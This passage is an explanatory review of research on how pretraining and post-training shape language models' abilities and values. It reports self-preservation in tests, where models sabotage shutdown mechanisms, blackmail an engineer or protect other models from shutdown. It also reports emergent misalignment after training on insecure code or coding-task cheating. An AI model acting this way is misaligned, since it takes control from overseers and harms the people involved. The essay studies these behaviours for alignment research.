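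Gandhi and colleagues conclude that certain habits may be necessary for this kind of improvement, but they compared small models on one game. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives examples of checking and backtracking in a larger Llama model after reinforcement learning alone. But that model had already been through instruction training, so the habits may have been present in a weak form before reinforcement learning.

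### Amplifying behaviour or creating it

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with four billion weights to a copy that had received reward training in mathematics. As the base model answered 120 competition problems, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens at each position. They inserted the trained model's token wherever the two differed, which was at only about 4% of positions.

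| Who chose the tokens | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice where the two differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where the two differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from reward training, and the single word "Alright" recovered about a third. This suggests that the base model already had most of the ability it needed but had to be steered to use it. But the mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% that were borrowed amount to about 250 choices per answer, and that many well-placed choices could contain a good deal of new skill.

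Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that base models catch up with reward-trained ones when both get many attempts at each problem. Reward training may therefore make a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, while making its answers less varied. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the base and trained models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

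*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for the opposite view, that reward training creates new abilities by improving the simpler steps from which a solution is built. Suppose a solution needs five steps and a base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will get all five right about once in 3,100 attempts. If reward training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model will get all five right 33% of the time. An experimenter who gave the base model 256 attempts would most likely see no success and call the ability new, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

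The calculation shows that part of this dispute is about what counts as new behaviour. A sequence of steps that a model practically never produces is new behaviour for most purposes, even if the model could already perform each step.

The clearest evidence that reward can create skill comes from networks with no pretraining. Marks and colleagues note that randomly initialised networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without examples of human play. For language models, they cite conflicting results. One set of models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, while small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Most of the reasoning experiments used small models and fairly short reward training. Marks and colleagues expect the view that post-training only brings out existing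 abilities to become less accurate as developers do more post-training.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Values are harder to measure than skills, which have right answers, but researchers can change the pretraining text and see whether a model's choices change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI. They then asked each model to take the role of an AI assistant and choose between two actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would help with many possible goals.

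| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices | On topics the added documents did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text, but those about good behaviour had a large effect, which extended to topics they did not cover. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the figure for ordinary text is better evidence of a weak preference than of a preference for misaligned actions.

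All four models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on extra documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. But the model pretrained on extra documents about bad behaviour also ended up better aligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target a behaviour the model already represents clearly. Pretraining therefore has lasting effects, but one can't always predict their direction from the base model.

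### Where the judge gets its preferences

When developers train a model on human feedback, they often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers. It plays the same role as the judge in the imaginary songbird, but it usually starts out as a language model too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models. They had each one score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

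Judges built on Google's Gemma models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and "freedom". The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own judges on identical preference data, and they traced it to the base models. Single words are a limited measure of values, but the result shows that two judges with the same training may reward different things, which can make it hard to keep the reward the same.

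### What later training can change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to track the opinions models expressed during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions quickly. Training one Llama model on real conversations with chatbots raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on a different set of examples made it more supportive of immigration.

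Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference optimisation then changed little, partly because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values. When they made the two kinds of answer differ in values, preference optimisation could change the model's opinions too.

The training method also affects how easily a model's existing leaning can be corrected. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven copies of a model different political leanings, from almost always matching the majority answer of Republicans to almost always matching that of Democrats. They then tried to restore balance by training the copies on new mixtures of opinions. Further supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture restored balance from every starting point. Preference optimisation needed a clear majority of opposing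 opinions to correct an extreme leaning. When training included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, no mixture restored balance from some starting points.

GRPO has the model answer a question several times and compares the rewards. If all the answers are the same, the model learns nothing from the comparison. If a model gives the opposing answer once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight answers will not include it, and the model learns nothing about it from those groups. Liu and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why GRPO exaggerates imbalances in the data less than other methods do, but it would also explain why it is hard to undo a strong preference with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it supplies the missing answer.

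### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, a general account of how pretraining and post-training fit together. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

The account helps explain why narrow training can have wide effects. When researchers trained models to write code with security holes in response to ordinary requests, the models' output also included wishes to harm people or take over the world. According to persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a summary on a personal website, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks had similar effects, including a desire for world domination and impulses towards sabotage.

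On the persona account, bad code is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose that a model initially gives a 2% chance to a malicious Assistant and 98% to a helpful one. Suppose also that a malicious character would insert a security hole half the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by

0.5 / 0.01 = 50.

One example raises the chance of malice from 2% to about 51%, and a second, independent example raises it to 98%. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds barely change. Consistent with this, researchers found that models stayed well behaved in other situations when the training prompts openly requested the insecure code. However, Marks and colleagues think that treating all fine-tuning as this kind of updating is somewhat too strong.

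Shard theory can explain the same result. When the user asks for bad code, the model produces it through a computation about following requests, so training strengthens that computation. If the user hasn't asked for bad code, training may strengthen a computation about deceiving the user, which could then influence other decisions. Both explanations require the model to already have the relevant concepts. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the wider misbehaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

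Training on narrow cheating therefore changes much more than the targeted behaviour, but the wider changes seem to draw largely on what the model learned in pretraining. One could test this by removing stories of malicious programmers from the pretraining text and then repeating the training on insecure code. If that training brings out a character learned from such stories, the wider misbehaviour should weaken.

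Other evidence fits this account less well. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. When heads meant the preferred task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the message, its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The bias therefore appeared during post-training, and it affected how the model predicted the user's words as well as the Assistant's. For this reason, Anthropic is unsure whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, beyond those of the characters they simulate, and whether the account will hold for models with much more post-training.

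### Apparent self-preservation

In some tests, language models interfere with attempts to shut them down. At least three things besides a survival instinct could explain this behaviour, and they make different predictions. The model may be imitating stories in which machines resist shutdown. It may have inferred that it can't finish an assigned task once it is off. Or reward training may have strengthened actions that kept it running.

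| Change to the experiment | Imitation | Assigned goal | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the model has read about AI | Resistance changes | Little change | Little change |
| Request shutdown only after the task is finished | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue |
| Test copies saved before and during reward training | Present before reward | Present once the model can plan well enough | Appears or grows with reward |

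*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and the wording of the instructions made a considerable difference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the results for most models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

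Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version of this experiment that directly tested the role of the assigned goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it was told that requesting the next one would shut it down. With no advance instruction about shutdown, it made the request immediately in 7% of trials. The rate rose to 84% when the instructions told it to allow shutdown, and to 100% of 1,000 trials when they made clear that this took priority over the maths. It still complied every time when the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

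The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. If it had a strong drive to survive, finishing the maths should have made no difference. (No failures in 1,000 trials means that the true rate in this setting is probably below 0.3%, but the model often suspected that the situation was a puzzle.)

Google DeepMind's researchers attribute the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A reader replied that the model still reasoned that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and that clear instructions had only outweighed this reasoning. Both could be right. Given the experiment, the behaviour can be explained without a separate drive to survive, but a model that protects itself whenever it has unfinished work could still be dangerous.

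Blackmail by language models gives more support to imitation. In one fictional test, a model reads company emails and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal such secrets. It concludes that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

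In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had improved only the Claude character. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

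The assigned goal could still be a cause. One model reasoned that it had to prevent its shutdown to pursue its "primary goal of serving American interests". Stories may teach a model to reason this way, so both explanations can be true. Showing that good stories reduce blackmail doesn't prove that bad stories caused it.

The evidence against direct reward is weaker than Kutasov and colleagues suggest. They found that models became better behaved during reinforcement learning, but they used training tasks meant to make models harmless. Training on long coding tasks might have a different effect, because it rewards finished work and so could strengthen any behaviour that gets a model past an interruption. To test this, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same tasks with the same rewards, except that only some copies could earn more reward by avoiding an interruption.

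Other tests detect self-preserving behaviour without identifying its cause. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judges the same performance figures twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. A model that favours whichever system it is playing is biased, but it could have learned this from pretraining text in which people defend their own jobs. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that risky choices are associated with stronger activity along an internal direction linked to self-preservation. The model could have learned that direction from stories in its pretraining text or from reward training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the studies it reviewed can't distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler patterns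 that the scenario triggers.

Models sometimes also protect other models from shutdown, according to Fortune (2026). A reward for avoiding one's own shutdown would not obviously produce this behaviour. The University of California researchers who studied it suggest that models may have learned it from human text, in which people often protect relatives and even strangers. Another explanation they suggest is a general aversion to harming other agents, which post-training could have taught or strengthened.
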